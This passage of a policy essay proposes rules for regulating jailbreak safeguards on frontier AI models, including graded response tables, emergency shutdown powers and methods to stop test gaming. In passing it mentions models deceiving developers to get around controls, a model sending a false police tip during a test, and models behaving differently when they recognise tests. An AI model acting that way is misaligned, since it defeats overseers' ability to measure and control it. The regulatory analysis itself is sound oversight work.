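American food safety rules require such a process. A meat plant has to identify the hazards at every stage, choose the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. It must keep records and, when it exceeds a limit, find and remove the cause. Government inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. A developer could likewise list every place that holds a copy of the weights, set a limit on how fast data can leave, and investigate every breach.

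Coglianese and Lazer also show when requiring firms to plan is enough. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, it will spend no more than $100,000 on planning. A law can make it spend more, and if the firm then finds a saving, it will act on the plan voluntarily. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to make plans but not to follow them.

Protecting model weights partly fits this pattern, since the weights are among a developer's most valuable property. Jailbreak safeguards fit it badly because stricter classifiers annoy paying customers, while third parties would suffer most of the harm from an attack. A regulator would therefore have to make developers carry out their plans for these safeguards.

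Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI varies too much and changes too quickly for uniform performance tests. They would rather have regulators oversee how companies manage risks. They accept, though, that a standard test could be reasonable for an AI tool with a narrow purpose, such as a car's braking system. A frontier model has many uses, but a test of whether it will write an exploit for a stranger is also fairly narrow. Their objection is stronger against a single score for a model's overall safety.

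### The best case for judgement

Officials may not need many written rules, because only six companies signed the White House Accord and a small team could get to know them all well. New hazards are another reason to rely on judgement, because a rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Few people writing a jailbreak rule in 2025 would have included a model that sends a false tip to the police during a test. A rule can also go out of date within months, and officials sometimes have secret evidence that they could not write into one.

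*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for these reasons, and adding specific rules as regulators learn. It also recommends that regulators supervise companies closely and urgently build up their own expertise, which is much more than occasional private talks.

Officials can learn from early cases what a good rule should contain. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* pointed out that enforcement decisions become precedents, which together begin to work like a rule. But other companies can use these precedents only if they can read the decisions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the June order, the reason for it, or its legal basis.

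Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind their advice and wrote that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions were contested. One was that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Anthropic survived the June shutdown, but its customers lost a working product within hours, so the uncertainty also affects people who have no part in the negotiations. Another was that regulators have limited expertise, which is less true of Britain now that UK AISI finds jailbreaks developers have missed. A third, that risks are poorly understood and change quickly, still holds. Together, these points favour rules for recurring cases, such as reported jailbreaks, while leaving some room for judgement in unexpected ones.

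### The parts of a decision rule

Congress would probably have to put at least the outline into law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one. Whichever body runs the tests could set the details.

The rule would start with a published trigger, so that officials could not act on one report and ignore a similar one because of who sent it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what matters and what can be measured. It matters whether a criminal gets dangerous help, while testers can measure how often a technique gets usable answers to a set list of requests. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed auditors, lists triggers for a "critical safety incident". According to *Congress moves at tech pace*,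 three of the four require no actual harm: unauthorised access to weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. None of those three would cover an ordinary jailbreak, so a jailbreak rule would need its own trigger.

Before acting, the regulator would try the same technique on every model of similar ability. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that in June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. The check would stop officials from singling out one company for a weakness that its rivals share. But if five companies' models had the same serious flaw, all five would still have to repair it. If an open-weight model gave the same help to anyone who downloaded it, suspending those five would achieve little.

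*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues that regulators should attach specific actions to each level of risk, because a company's promise that it "may pause" commits it to very little. The table gives an example for cyber jailbreaks, using invented figures. The regulator would use the table only when no open-weight model gave the same help.

| Share of test requests on which the jailbreak works | Response |
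|---|---|
| Under 1% | The company records it and deals with it in its next update |
| 1% to under 20% | The company repairs it within 14 days |
| 20% or more | The company blocks that kind of request within 48 hours and repairs the flaw within 7 days |
| 20% or more, and the company has not blocked it in time | The regulator suspends the model for up to 10 days, renewable after a failed retest |

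With graded responses, officials don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down a whole model. A severity level, such as one from the CJS scale, could replace the percentages, and a fuller table would also include whether attackers were already using the jailbreak. Any response should leave the company able to fix the problem. Rozenshtein noted that an export control on Fable 5's weights could have denied access to some of the foreign researchers needed for the fix.

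Deadlines should bind the regulator too. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and no published deadline required officials to reach a decision. The rule could give the regulator five working days to retest a repaired model. The restriction would then end unless an official certified in writing that the danger remained. This exception would let the regulator keep a dangerous model offline when testers were too busy to meet the deadline, but an official would have to take responsibility for each delay.

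Officials should also give detailed written reasons, which Anthropic said the June letter lacked. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. OpenAI and Google would have learned most of what they needed to know from those three answers. If part of the evidence were secret, officials could publish a summary and show the rest to company lawyers with security clearances.

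Requiring written reasons also makes it easier for someone else to catch a mistake. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the Fable 5 order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

A company needs a quick way to appeal, because developers replace models so fast that winning in court a year later would help very little. A technical panel could rerun a disputed test within ten days and leave legal questions to a judge. The June order raised a real legal question because, according to Rozenshtein, export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

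Some dangers require action before this process is complete. Anthropic says it would start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the worst kind, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids. Officials would need the power to act just as quickly if a company refused to. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies.

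Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticised three November proposals from California and Congress for not defining what would trigger emergency powers. None had become law. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would limit an emergency power to imminent threats that outpace the existing standards, and would require prompt court review of its use. The power should also expire, perhaps after ten days, unless a judge extends it. Otherwise officials could avoid an inconvenient ordinary rule by declaring one emergency after another.

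Finally, the regulator has to revise the test on a schedule, so that it keeps up with new models and officials can't rewrite it in the middle of a dispute. ARI would never let standards fall below a level already set, which would stop companies from lobbying for an easier pass mark. But restricting an ability in closed models does little once anyone can download a model that has it. The regulator could therefore rule out raising the permitted attack success rate but still remove abilities from its restricted list.

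### Two invented companies with the same flaw

Alder and Birch are hypothetical companies whose models are equally good at hacking. A researcher finds a jailbreak that gets both models to write working attacks on business software, something no open-weight model can do.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 2 million |
| Share of test requests on which the jailbreak works | 4% | 60% |
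| Monitoring | Closes an account after about ten attempts | None |
| Outcome of talks | Suspended for three weeks | 60 days to repair |
| Outcome under the rule | 14 days to repair | 48 hours to block such requests, 7 days to repair |

In the talks, officials start with Alder because the researcher works for one of its largest customers, whose chief executive knows a cabinet secretary. They worry about Alder's 200 million users and ask it to withdraw its model. Alder argues that its safeguards stop nearly every attempt, and after two days the officials lose patience and suspend the model. Birch reads about the case, calls the officials first and offers a repair within 60 days. They are relieved to have a cooperative company and accept. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but the safer model is offline, and both its customers and its attackers can switch to Birch.

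Under the rule, the regulator tests both models within three days. At Alder, an attacker who tries ten different requests has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34) before losing the account. The flaw is worth repairing, but a 14-day deadline is reasonable. At Birch, an attacker is almost certain to succeed within ten attempts and can then keep making requests. Birch must block all such requests within two days, but its customers can still use the model for everything else.

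The same row of the table applies however many users a company has, because an attacker can open an account with either company. But shutting down a model with more users causes more disruption. Three weeks without Alder's model means 4.2 billion lost user-days, compared with 42 million for Birch. This is a good reason to try narrow restrictions before suspension, but not to go easier on large companies, which would then have less reason to maintain their safeguards.

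### A case the rule gets wrong

Suppose someone finds a second jailbreak in Alder's model. It works on only 6 of 200 test requests, or 3%, so the rule gives Alder 14 days. But all six requests concern one industrial controller that many water plants use, and the jailbreak works every time for that controller. Its failure on the other 194 requests doesn't hinder an attacker interested only in water plants, so 14 days is too long.

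The rule could let a named official move a response one row up or down the table. The official would have to publish reasons, treat any other company with the same flaw the same way, and end the change once the model passed a retest. In this case the official would move Alder up a row, and Alder would have to block questions about the controller within 48 hours. Anything stronger would require the emergency power. An official could also move a case down, for example if hospitals under attack needed the blocked function to find flaws in their own systems.

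Limiting officials' discretion limits the damage from a bad decision. An official who overreacted to Alder's second jailbreak could block one kind of request from its customers, but could not take the whole model offline. Ayobami describes a precedent in banking law, where the Federal Reserve may choose whether to apply tougher requirements to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion, so its discretion has lower and upper limits.

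The regulator should then correct the rule at the next revision, for example by basing the response on the worst-affected kind of target instead of the average across all requests. It should also publish how often officials depart from the table. If they had moved one company up in eight of its ten cases and its rivals in one of ten, they would need to explain the difference.

### Gaming the test

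A published rule shows companies what they must do to pass, and some will do it without making their models safer. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could cheat in the same way, and a model that recognises tests might behave differently in them even if nobody at the company intended it.

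Training a classifier on the test's own attacks stops those attacks, including when real criminals use them, but new ones may still get through. After a repair, the regulator should therefore try variations of the attacks that the company has not seen.

Leaked questions can inflate a score. If a model blocks 90% of unfamiliar attacks and every attack in its training data, leaking half the test raises its score from 90% to 95%. The regulator can check for leaks by adding new questions to each round of testing. If none of 200 old attacks succeeded but 20 of 200 equally difficult new ones did, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The company might still have done nothing wrong, since the old attacks could have become public and every developer might have learned to block them. The regulator should discard the old results before accusing anyone.

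A company can also pass narrowly by luck, especially if it can retake the test. Suppose the limit is 5% and the test has 300 requests, so a model passes if attacks succeed on no more than 15. A model with a true attack success rate of 6% should fail, but it would pass about 28% of the time. With five tries, it would have about an 80% chance of passing at least once. The regulator could prevent this by combining the results of all the attempts, unless the company had changed its safeguards in between. Graded responses also make a narrow pass matter less, because a company that slightly exceeds a limit moves by only one row.

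Private questions make most of this harder, but they also make it harder for a company to prepare or to challenge a bad result. School exams handle the preparation problem well enough by telling students the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A jailbreak test could work similarly. With a pool of attacks as large as FAR.AI's, a regulator could publish the types of attack and draw a new secret sample for each test. Developers would know what to defend against but could not memorise the answers.

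Rotating the questions is unfair in a different way, because one company may get a harder set than another. The Federal Reserve avoids this in its bank stress tests by writing new economic scenarios each year and giving the same ones to every bank. An AI regulator could test competing models on the same sample of questions in the same week. This would be much harder with cyber ranges, which are slow to build.

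Surprise checks are best for catching a company that submits a strict version for testing and sells a looser one. Testers would open ordinary accounts and attack the product customers use, much as GAO did. No company would be at a disadvantage as long as the written rule allowed checks on any day. Surprise checks can't reach unreleased models, so they could not replace testing before launch.

The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't justify keeping the pass mark or the consequences secret. A developer can fake a good score by training on leaked questions, but a developer that knows the permitted attack success rate still has to build safeguards that meet it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the White House's unpublished framework, according to a Semafor report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus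 through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

Companies also need a way to check the grading. If an automatic grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, as FAR.AI's did, a test of 300 requests would produce about seven false successes. Under the hypothetical table, that would be enough to give a model that resisted every attack a 14-day repair deadline. The regulator should have people recheck every success that could change the outcome, and let the company see the disputed answers in confidence. The regulator would then have to retire those questions, so it would need to write many more than a single test uses.
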